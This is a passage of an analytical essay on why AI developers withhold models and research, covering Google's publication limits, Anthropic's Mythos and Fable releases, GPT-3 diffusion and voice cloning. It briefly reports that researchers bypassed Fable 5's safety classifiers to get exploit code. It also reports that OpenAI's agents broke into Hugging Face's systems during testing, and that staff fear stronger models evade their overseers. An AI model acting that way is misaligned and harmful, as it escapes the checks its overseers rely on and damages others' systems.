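There may also have been a legal reason, since Fox Business notes that copyrighted training material could expose companies to lawsuits. Publishing a list of the data would make it easier to sue.

### Google's new rule for papers

Google made a similar change a month before GPT-4 appeared. Jeff Dean had run the company's AI research much like a university department, and his researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. At a meeting in February 2023, he told them they could share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. The Washington Post reported this in May 2023, in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, citing two people who knew about the meeting.

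Dean's reason was that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. The best example was the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, which OpenAI used to build the GPT models.

This is much better evidence of motive than a press release, because Dean was explaining a rule to the people who had to follow it. He gave a commercial reason, although safety would have sounded nobler. The staff seem to have understood the rule as commercial too. Many reacted to the announcement with cheerful emoji, and one attendee said that OpenAI "was beating us at our own game".

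Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher whom Google had laid off that January, described the change as a move from peacetime to wartime. He wrote that publishing in peacetime helps the whole field grow, but in wartime a company also has to care how much of the field its competitors are winning. In the earlier rule for releasing a model, this means K, the value of secrecy, had risen sharply.

Under the rule, Google researchers worried that others would publish their discoveries first, and some left because of the restrictions. One former researcher said a paper could need repeated, intense reviews by senior staff. Others feared Google could use the process to suppress awkward findings, like those in the 2020 paper Timnit Gebru co-wrote on the risks of large language models.

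In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, formed by merging Google's two main AI laboratories, had tightened its rules further. Seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper that the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some papers now had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals before publishing, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The delay applied to generative AI papers that the company considered "strategic", according to Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

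According to Investing.com's summary, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. The reply, as summarised, does not mention safety and comes close to confirming the scientists' explanation.

DeepMind seems to have held back some research to protect its reputation rather than its methods. Three former scientists said that the company was reluctant to publish work showing Gemini's weaknesses compared with other models. Such a paper would give a competitor little technical help but plenty of material for advertising. Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Neither motive explains this well, since the work would have embarrassed OpenAI. Perhaps DeepMind wanted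 to avoid a public quarrel in which each company published the other's faults.

### How much the companies still publish

Companies still publish research. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

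| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, adjusted for authorship | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Citations | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per paper | about 78 | about 22 |

OpenAI accounted for only 64 of the companies' papers and Anthropic for 62, even though the count includes research posts on their websites. Google DeepMind had 69,453 citations, more than half of the companies' total, so a tighter publication rule there matters more to other researchers than the same rule would at most laboratories.

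Strauss and colleagues write that companies increasingly keep their findings internal. The totals in the table cannot confirm this, because they combine the whole period and leave out papers that companies wrote but did not publish. Citations also take years to build up, so citation counts mostly reflect work from before the restrictions. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's rules marked "the end of an era of openness", though companies can still publish hundreds of papers a year while keeping back the few that matter most to rivals.

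### From hidden models to hidden papers

Google and OpenAI both changed which part they kept back.

| Model | What the public could use | What the developer explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | A much smaller version | The method, but not the training code or data |
| LaMDA, January 2022 | Nothing, until narrow demos that August | Network dimensions, mix of training data and training time |
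| GPT-4, March 2023 | The model, through paid access | Very little about how OpenAI built it |
| Gemini, 2025 | The model | Some strategic research, after a delay of six months |

A desire to protect its methods is a poor explanation for why Google kept LaMDA unreleased. A competitor can learn more about how to build a chatbot from a list of its training settings than from chatting with it, so a company guarding its methods would withhold the settings first. Google published LaMDA's settings in a paper but refused to let the public chat with the model.

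Google later opened Gemini to hundreds of millions of people while it delayed papers that only specialists would read. This fits a wish to keep its methods from rivals well. If Google had mainly feared harm from users, it would have restricted the chatbot more than the research. Dean's explanation to his staff and the DeepMind scientists' accounts also support this reading.

The best reason to doubt this reading of LaMDA is that competitors can learn things from a chatbot that they can't learn from a paper, because they can collect its replies and train their own models on them. Kahn mentions reports, which Google denies, that it tried to improve Bard with ChatGPT answers that users had posted online. Google also kept LaMDA's weights, code and human ratings, and few organisations could have afforded to train a model that large. On this view, Google could publish the paper and still protect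 the expensive part of its knowledge.

The objection is fairly strong against releasing LaMDA's weights or opening it to millions of users, but much weaker against a small demo, because Google could have limited how many replies anyone collected. AI Test Kitchen later worked roughly this way.

Publishing the LaMDA paper and withholding the model may also have been separate decisions, since researchers in a department that behaved like a university wanted to publish, while executives elsewhere decided what to launch. The paper might then reflect academic habit and reveal little about the executives' motives. But Google had reviewers who could stop a paper, as Gebru's case had shown in 2020. They let the LaMDA paper through, so the company cannot have considered its contents a very valuable secret at the time.

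## Models held back because of what they can do

Google held LaMDA back partly because of its flaws, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since held back models for being too good at some tasks.

A model has a dangerous capability if it is good enough at something, such as breaking into computers, to help cause serious harm. A company can limit a voice cloner to preset voices and still sell it, but a general model's dangerous capabilities are harder to remove because they often come from the same abilities that make it useful. Anthropic, for example, attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which many customers want.

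The harm may come from users who ask the model to attack a hospital's network, or from the model if it attacks one without being asked. A company may also worry that releasing a strong new model could make its rivals hurry and skip safety work, which would do harm even if every customer behaves well.

### The first Claude

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. NDTV quotes him as saying Anthropic withheld it because it worried that releasing it would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

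Anthropic gave a similar reason in March 2023, when it wrote that it had begun deploying Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. One would expect a company afraid of a race to wait for this, because a model no better than its rivals' gives them little reason to hurry. But ChatGPT had been out for more than three months by then, so even this earlier statement was written partly with hindsight.

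Fear for its reputation is a weaker explanation for Anthropic than for Google, because Anthropic was a young company without a famous product to protect. The possibility that Claude was unfinished is harder to rule out, since outsiders know little about how well the 2022 version worked.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic thought it was giving up. Google's leaders admit that they underestimated chatbots, whereas Amodei says Anthropic "could see the power of the models". If so, Anthropic knowingly made the larger sacrifice. But he may have recognised how large it was only after ChatGPT succeeded.

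By Amodei's account, Anthropic changed its mind because OpenAI had already started the race, so withholding Claude could no longer prevent it. But Anthropic's later releases don't seem to have been determined by a fear of speeding up rivals. By June 2026 it was selling a model that it said beat OpenAI's and Google's on every benchmark.

### What Mythos Preview could do

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it cited the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (code that uses them). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

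The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another that had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

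Outsiders could check these claims better than Microsoft's claims about VALL-E 2, for which they had only selected clips and scores. The software's maintainers had already fixed the three flaws. For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had them in April.

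The software developer Willison thought the situation sounded like "an industry-wide reckoning in the making" and might justify a huge investment in preparing for the many vulnerabilities to come.

### Who got access

Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws, and share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

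| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small group of vetted partners |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers, after a government order |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Some American organisations, with government approval |
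| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public again |
| November | Fable 5.2 | The public |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists |

The public therefore waited nine weeks for a model of this class. The version with fewer safeguards was still restricted in November, though Anthropic had made it easier to apply for access. In October, the company had opened three levels of access to qualifying security professionals.

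### From Mythos to Fable

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and differ mainly in a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's output. If a classifier detects a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Fable 5 passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the limit would still get nothing dangerous. It had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

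In April, Anthropic said that releasing Mythos-class models widely would depend on better safeguards, and it added some before the release. The safeguards also had drawbacks for Anthropic, because customers complained about blocked requests and some disliked a new rule that the company would keep their data for 30 days to investigate abuse. This is fairly good evidence that safety affected the timing.

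On 2 June, however, one week before Fable's launch, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the "highly robust safeguards" needed for a general release. Anthropic later said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so the safeguards must already have existed in some form.

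Anthropic may have meant that it could not yet block dangerous requests without also blocking many legitimate ones. It admitted that Fable 5 had this problem. But the June statement gave readers little reason to expect a public release within a week, and Anthropic had not published a test score that the safeguards had to reach.

By November Anthropic was withholding certain answers rather than the whole model, which it could do only because it kept the weights.

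### Other reasons to hold Mythos back

The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that Mythos needed so much computing power to run that Anthropic didn't have enough for a full release. On this theory, later deals for more computing power made Fable 5 possible.

The prices offer some support for the idea that Anthropic was short of chips, since a company in that position would be expected to charge a lot at first and less as it got more of them. Compared with Anthropic's Opus models, Mythos Preview cost about five times as much and Fable 5 cost twice as much. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed the newest version at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the Preview's price.

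Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially. The loss would be smaller if the company had no spare capacity to sell, because a shortage lowers R, the gain from release in the earlier rule for releasing a model.

A shortage of computing may explain part of the nine-week wait, but it cannot explain why Anthropic kept restricting Mythos 5 after June. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, so the same question should take about as much computing on either. Anthropic had enough capacity to offer Fable 5 to the public and still kept Mythos 5 for vetted users.

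Anthropic also had reason to fear distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the answers of Anthropic's model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 refuses requests that look like distillation. These refusals protect Anthropic's business, but they may also protect the public, because a copy could have the original's hacking skills without its safeguards.

Anthropic's choice of partners is evidence that it did not delay Mythos mainly to prevent copying. On the first day, it gave access to Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop their own AI models and would be among the companies best able to learn from Mythos. Their contracts may have forbidden copying, but a company mainly worried about copying would probably have started with banks and power companies.

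Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive, because Anthropic got so much of it. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asks why, if Mythos is so dangerous, the company released Fable at all and then fought the government over it. It still describes Anthropic's actions as understandable, but says the way the company justifies them encourages cynics.

Blocking some of Fable's answers is a reasonable response to the first part of that question, provided the blocks work. The fixed vulnerabilities also show that the danger was real, but they don't show that Anthropic announced it as modestly as it could have. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published a system card for a model it wasn't selling.

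Some of Anthropic's researchers deny that its warnings are marketing. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied, "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

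Coxon had less reason than a current employee to please the company. But the statement is about AI in general, and people who sincerely fear AI can still run an effective publicity campaign about one model.

### Orders and requests from the government

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June because the US government used export controls to bar every foreign national from the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone.

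The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

It still trained a new classifier, which by its own figures blocked the researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day, after 19 days without it.

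In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's standard would essentially stop all new releases if applied to everyone. It said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. This objection was consistent with Anthropic's earlier warnings if the bypass really added nothing to what other models could do, though the company also had a commercial interest in resuming sales.

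OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. The company said the government had requested the limited release, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* cites a Politico report that gives the same account. According to the intelligence firm RANE (2026), OpenAI also said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

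The limited release of GPT-5.6 is therefore very weak evidence that OpenAI itself had safety concerns, and better evidence that it feared what the government might do. An executive order of 2 June had said that it created no licensing requirement for AI models. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order against Anthropic made a supposedly voluntary programme compulsory in practice, because it implicitly threatened every other developer.

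The think tank's Adam Conner returned to the subject in October in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The government had still not published its framework for reviewing models, and Conner pointed out that nobody outside knew which models it covered. This secrecy also makes companies' motives harder to judge, because if a developer delays a model without explanation, outsiders may not know whether it decided to wait or officials asked it to.

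OpenAI's delay of its Astra model in August looks more voluntary. The company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" danger level in its own safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it said the model had reached that level for cybersecurity. It planned to release Astra broadly soon but limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

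Most of that policy dated from 2023, so OpenAI had not invented the threshold to explain this delay. The delay is therefore better evidence of a safety motive than the GPT-5.6 case. However, OpenAI was rewriting the policy while it decided what to do with Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and needed to persuade investors that they were growing and governments that their models were safe.

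### Staff who doubt the next models can be released

By November, some employees thought better safeguards might not be enough. Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models far more powerful than anything on the market. Their main worry was that more capable models are better at evading the people and tests meant to control them.

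The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some proposed keeping future models in-house.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a story about confidential work, so it is unlikely that a few disgruntled people invented the concern. But their accounts don't show how common it is among the thousands who work at the two companies. Most of the sources were unnamed, so readers cannot tell how many had worked with the models.

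Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought the executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. Marks, a researcher, gave a different impression in September when he told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

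Both accounts can be right, because an executive may be very worried and still release a model. In the earlier rule, R can outweigh w even when w is well above zero.

An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security. Six days after the article appeared, Anthropic announced the six-week delay of its newest model. The delay is consistent with that statement, but much shorter than some of the employees wanted.

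### Withheld from the public but in use

A company may use a model heavily without releasing it to the public. In August Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased system it called Model 2 for coding, data generation and multi-step tasks. It had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

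This might suggest that Anthropic keeps its best tools to itself to stay ahead. The company replied that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell, and that Model 2 was a smaller advance than Mythos had been. Anthropic did not say that Model 2 was too dangerous to release, so an unreleased model is not necessarily an example of restraint.

The best-known result from an unreleased model is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. An Anthropic mathematician proved it in November 2026 with a research version of Claude that the public could not use. The company gained great prestige from the model without selling access to it.

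A company that withholds a model loses sales, but it can still use the model to write code, help train the next model and make discoveries. If computing power is scarce, the company may even prefer to give that power to its own researchers instead of customers. But a company can use a model internally and sell it at the same time, so the value of internal use is a reason to withhold the model only if customers would compete for the same chips or help rivals catch up.

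Heavy internal use makes sense if a company is mainly worried about criminals, because it can choose and monitor its own staff. It makes less sense if the company fears that the model will act on its own. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) recounts that, during testing that year, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged this problem in a reply to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

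Some of the people Mills interviewed nevertheless favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies and offering products for business, science and mathematics to the public. A company could then earn a lot from a model it never released, so withholding that model would be weaker evidence that the company was concerned for the public.

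## Whether holding a model back reduces harm

A company's motive for withholding a model does not determine whether withholding it reduces harm. OpenAI may have kept voice copying from the public out of concern for fraud victims, but fraudsters could already buy voice cloning from start-ups, so the decision may have prevented little fraud. Even if Google kept LaMDA private mainly to protect its reputation, it still spared people any dangerous advice the chatbot would have given them. The effect of a delay depends on how soon people can get the same ability elsewhere and on whether anyone uses the time to prepare.

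### How a withheld ability reaches others

A model's weights can leak, as Stable Diffusion's did, but its abilities can spread even without a leak. A competitor may follow a published method, work it out independently, hire people who know it, or launch a similar product first.

Google's 2018 voice cloner spread through a paper that explained the system but provided no code. Jemine rebuilt it for a master's thesis at the University of Liège, *Real-time Voice Cloning* (2019), and put the code online for anyone to use. Google had already described the system's three networks in earlier papers, and other programmers had posted code for versions of two of them. Jemine trained the system on public recordings, using four graphics chips for the synthesizer, and Google's researchers answered a question from Jemine about a detail of the training.

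The copy sometimes paused in odd places, and Jemine could not arrange the listening tests that would have shown how close it came to Google's version. Still, Jemine defended the thesis in June 2019, so Google's lead lasted about a year before one student copied its system.

Employees who leave also take knowledge with them, including details that papers tend to omit, such as which experiments failed. Their old employer keeps the weights, but they can train a new model.

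### Cottier's estimates for GPT-3

Ben Cottier tried to quantify some of these routes in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which he wrote for Rethink Priorities in 2022. He studied GPT-3 and eight similar language models. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in May 2020 but offered it only through an API. Two of the projects set out to copy it. Meta succeeded with OPT-175B, while the volunteer group EleutherAI produced a much smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B.

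The table gives his best guesses. He was 90 per cent confident that the true figure lay within each range.

| Decision | Estimated effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing all the training settings | Saves a copier 8% of the computing cost | 1% to 20% |
| Publishing GPT-3's settings | Saved EleutherAI one month | 0 to 3 months |
| Not publishing training code | Delayed EleutherAI by two months | 1 to 6 months |
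| Not publishing training code | Delayed Meta by two weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Not publishing large datasets or the code to prepare them | Delayed EleutherAI by four weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

These are one analyst's judgments. Cottier consulted about 30 experts but warns that much of his data is highly uncertain and that many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition. Nobody can test how much sooner EleutherAI would have finished if the code had been published in 2020.

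If he is even roughly right, hiding code delays a competitor by weeks or months, and delays a rich competitor less than a poor one. Money was a bigger obstacle. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on the final training run for GPT-3, and that Meta spent $1.7 million on the final run for its copy two years later. It took 23 months for a model as good as GPT-3 to become downloadable, and researchers had to apply for it.

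Running a model the size of GPT-3 costs far less than training one. Cottier calculated that someone with the weights of BLOOM, which is that size, could generate 150 million words in a day for $240. So a model that is expensive to train is much easier to contain before its weights get out than afterwards.

He also found that publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up its imitators more than anything else. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers and the computing power, but they didn't know that a model like this would be so useful. DeepMind had built a better one within seven months of GPT-3's publication.

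A company that announces a model but withholds it still shows competitors that such a model can be built. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, Microsoft with VALL-E 2 and Anthropic with Mythos Preview. Saying nothing would reveal less, but it would give banks and software maintainers no warning. Delaying the announcement is a compromise. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months, and DeepMind a paper of its own for nine, partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. He thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of such models, but he didn't estimate by how much.

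### Were his forecasts of secrecy right?

Cottier was 70 per cent confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would on average publish less about their language models than before, and 65 per cent confident that Google would openly release fewer of its best models.

Both forecasts have held up well. In all of Cottier's cases, the developers had published their training settings and network designs. OpenAI stopped doing so with GPT-4, a few months after he finished writing. Google told its researchers to wait to publish until their work had become a product, DeepMind began delaying some papers by six months, and Google has not released the weights of its Gemini models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, but not those of GPT-5.

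Cottier expected more secrecy to do more good than harm, because he thinks very advanced AI is less dangerous if it spreads more slowly and less widely. If he is right, Google's rule for papers may do some good even though Google adopted it to beat OpenAI.

### How much delay the voice companies gained

GPT-3 is a poor guide to voice cloning because voice cloners cost much less to train. Microsoft's researchers needed 16 graphics chips to train VALL-E 2, which a start-up or a university department can afford.

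The table compares three systems with the alternatives that outsiders could use.

| System held back | Alternative | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Google's voice cloner, described in 2018 | Jemine's open version, June 2019 | A year |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, developed in late 2022 | ElevenLabs' paid service, from about January 2023 | A few months at most |
| Microsoft's VALL-E 2, announced in 2024 | Microsoft's own downloadable VibeVoice, August 2025 | About a year |

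These figures probably overstate the delays, because other alternatives may have appeared earlier. They could also understate them if the alternatives were worse, and nobody has published a test of each pair under the same conditions. Shevlane estimated a delay of four to seven months for GPT-2, so a year or less seems typical for a model that others can afford to copy.

OpenAI's delay had the least effect on what criminals could get. The company withheld voice cloning from most customers until December 2025, nearly three years after ElevenLabs opened. The consultant behind the January 2024 calls that faked Biden's voice used ElevenLabs, according to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman's 2025 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee for the non-profit Consumer Reports.

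### What the start-ups' safeguards stopped

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published a test of voice-cloning products from six companies, announced in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from audio publicly available online, and easily succeeded with the products from ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four companies only asked customers to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the right to use the voice.

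Descript and Resemble AI made it harder to copy a voice by requiring customers to speak a particular phrase beforehand. Four of the six companies, including Descript, asked for only a name or an email address to open an account, so an investigator would have struggled to trace a fake to the person who made it. Brookman recommended that companies also collect credit card details and block phrases common in scams.

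Consumer Reports chose the six companies to represent a range of practices, so its test doesn't show what share of the industry is careless, though a fraudster needs only one careless company.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) described a new test of Speechify in July 2026. Speechify had by then added a script for speakers to read, but the product did not check whether they had read it, and customers could skip the step by uploading a file. The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message from the New Hampshire calls. They also generated a call from a panicked grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail. The complaint is meant to persuade regulators to act against Speechify, but its claims are specific enough for anyone to check.

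Google asked for more when it opened its own service two months later. Constantin reported that the system checks whether the consent recording matches the voice in the sample and adds a watermark to every clip. These safeguards make Google's product less useful to criminals, but they don't prevent misuse of Speechify's.

### Voice cloners that anyone can download

People can avoid a company's monitoring by running a voice cloner at home. Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini* is free to download, works in 43 languages and copies a voice from a clip of five to ten seconds. The ten-line code example on its page doesn't include a check for the speaker's consent.

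Another downloadable family, Qwen3-TTS, can clone a voice from only three seconds of speech. Willison, in *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*, quotes its developers as saying that they trained it on more than five million hours of recordings, a hundred times as much as Microsoft used for VALL-E 2. Ronacher (2026), in *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, describes a programmer who cloned his own voice from 28 seconds of a conference talk while trying to make a narrator for a game he was building with his children. He found no documented way to make the cloned voice whisper or sound sad on command, a limitation that would matter more to a scammer than to a game designer.

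For its *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, Artificial Analysis has listeners choose which of two clips of the same text sounds more natural, then converts their votes into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. In mid-2026 the leaderboard listed 84 models, 15 of them with open weights. Fish Audio S2 Pro had the highest score of the open models, 1,117, followed by Step Audio EditX with 1,115 and Mistral's Voxtral TTS with 1,081. The 36-point gap between first and third means that listeners should prefer Fish Audio's model to Mistral's only about 55 per cent of the time.

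A later ranking from Artificial Analysis put Simba 3.2 first with a score of 1,229 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS third with 1,212. It compared the companies' own voices, so its scores can't show how far the open models trail. Neither ranking measures how closely a clone resembles a real person, the quality that matters most for fraud.

Hugging Face's *Open TTS Leaderboard* (2026) calls the pace of open releases "incredible". One small sign of change is that the French company Mistral kept its newest voice model, Voxtral 3, on its own servers, although people could download every earlier Voxtral (Bartlett, 2026, *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*). But a company that withholds a new model cannot take back the earlier ones that people already have.

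### Character.AI as a way out of Google

The two engineers who had pushed hardest for LaMDA's release, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, launched Character.AI's chatbots in 2022 after leaving Google. The public could hold open-ended conversations with these chatbots while Google kept LaMDA's weights in-house and still limited outside users to a few guided demos.

Cottier's work helps explain how they managed this so quickly. He found that expertise was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3, after computing power. He estimated that a team needed at least two years of combined experience training models with billions of parameters. Investors can give a start-up money for chips, but very few people had that experience in 2021, and two of them had just left Google.

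Google's caution still caused a delay. It first declined to release the chatbot in January 2020, and the public waited at least two years for something similar from the same engineers, longer than any of the delays for voice cloning. But the refusal was also part of why the engineers left, and Google then had no say over the safeguards on their next chatbot.

The new company also sold companionship, which carries a risk of dependence. The LaMDA paper had largely left slow effects like this to later research. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. The lawsuit shows that the risk had moved to another company, but not how common such harm is or whether Google would have prevented it by launching its own chatbot.

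### Is withholding pointless once others have released?

The usual argument against withholding is that a fraudster who can rent one good voice cloner gains little from a second. People reported to the FBI that they lost just over $5 million in 2025 to scams in which callers used a relative's cloned voice to beg for money. If one more voice cloner, from a large company, would have raised those losses by a fifth, withholding it for a year would have saved about $1 million, or $100 million if the true losses were a hundred times the reported ones. The fifth is a guess, and it should shrink as more alternatives appear.

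One argument for holding a model back is that even a short delay gives people time to build defences. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to look for software flaws before attackers had anything like it, and once a maintainer fixes a flaw, it stays fixed for everyone who installs the update. Voice cloning allows fewer fixes of this kind. Banks can stop accepting voices as passwords, as OpenAI urged in March 2024, but no software update can make people better at hearing that a voice is fake. OpenAI waited another 21 months before it widened access, and its main safeguard by then, a consent check, was not new. Those months seem to have added little to the public's defences except time for people to hear about voice-cloning scams.

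A large company's reach is a better reason for it to hold a model back. Organised criminals will look for the best tool wherever it is, but many people who misuse cloned voices are not organised criminals. Brookman mentions a Maryland school's athletic director who discussed his poor performance with the principal and then reportedly faked a recording of the principal making racist remarks. Someone with a grudge may not bother to find a specialist service or install a model, but he might use a voice-cloning feature in an app he already has. Google Assistant had more than 500 million monthly users when Google was experimenting with LaMDA in it. A large company can therefore prevent some casual misuse by staying out of the market, even if doing so barely affects professional fraud.

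Supporters also argue that one company's restraint encourages others. NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft all withheld language models in the year after GPT-2. But Microsoft gave away VibeVoice in 2025, and the example did not restrain students or start-ups. Withholding a model can also lead others to release one. GPT-3 was available through an API, but Rethink Priorities found that people still wanted the weights of such a model, and several groups then supplied them.

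A norm of withholding models is most likely to last where only a few companies can afford to build them, because those companies can watch one another and a student cannot build and release an equivalent. Only a few companies could afford to build a model like GPT-3 for about two years, but voice cloning was never really that expensive. Withholding should therefore delay public access longest for the most expensive models, at least while they stay expensive.

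### What withholding costs

Holding a model back prevents outsiders from examining it. This makes cloned voices harder to detect, because detectors do badly on systems absent from their training data, and their developers need samples from new voice cloners to keep up. A company can reduce the problem by letting vetted researchers use the model on its servers. Cottier supports this approach for the most advanced systems, but Google reportedly refused to allow this for LaMDA.

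Holding a model back also deprives some people of a useful tool. A voice cloner can give a patient back her own voice, as Voice Engine did for the young woman in Rhode Island, and a patient whose disease is progressing cannot always wait two years. Restricted access helps only the patients the company or its partners select. By 2024 others could turn to a start-up, so they may have lost less than it seems, though no one appears to have counted them.

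Many other users lose nothing when a company withholds only voice cloning. According to the Consumer Federation of America, Speechify's founder started the company to cope with his own dyslexia. Dyslexic readers need a clear voice, and a preset voice can be clear enough.

While OpenAI was turning away honest customers who needed a copied voice, some of them presumably went to companies that asked them only to tick a box. When a careful company stays out of a market, its less careful competitors get more customers and money.

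Withholding can also concentrate power. Brookman warned the senators that AI could strengthen the largest companies if they alone have the resources to benefit from it. A company that keeps a strong model for its own work gains an advantage that outsiders can't buy, and the model can still cause harm inside the company.

Cottier sees the same concentration partly as a benefit, since he wants fewer developers in the lead and prefers the more responsible ones to stay there. He also wants outsiders to scrutinise them, which is harder when they publish less. Whether concentration is good depends on whether it is worse for many groups to have a hazardous model or for a few companies to operate with nobody able to check them. Many groups can already clone voices, and the danger from that is modest, so concentrating control now would achieve little. The case for limiting access is much stronger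 for a model that can break into most of the world's software.

### What has been measured

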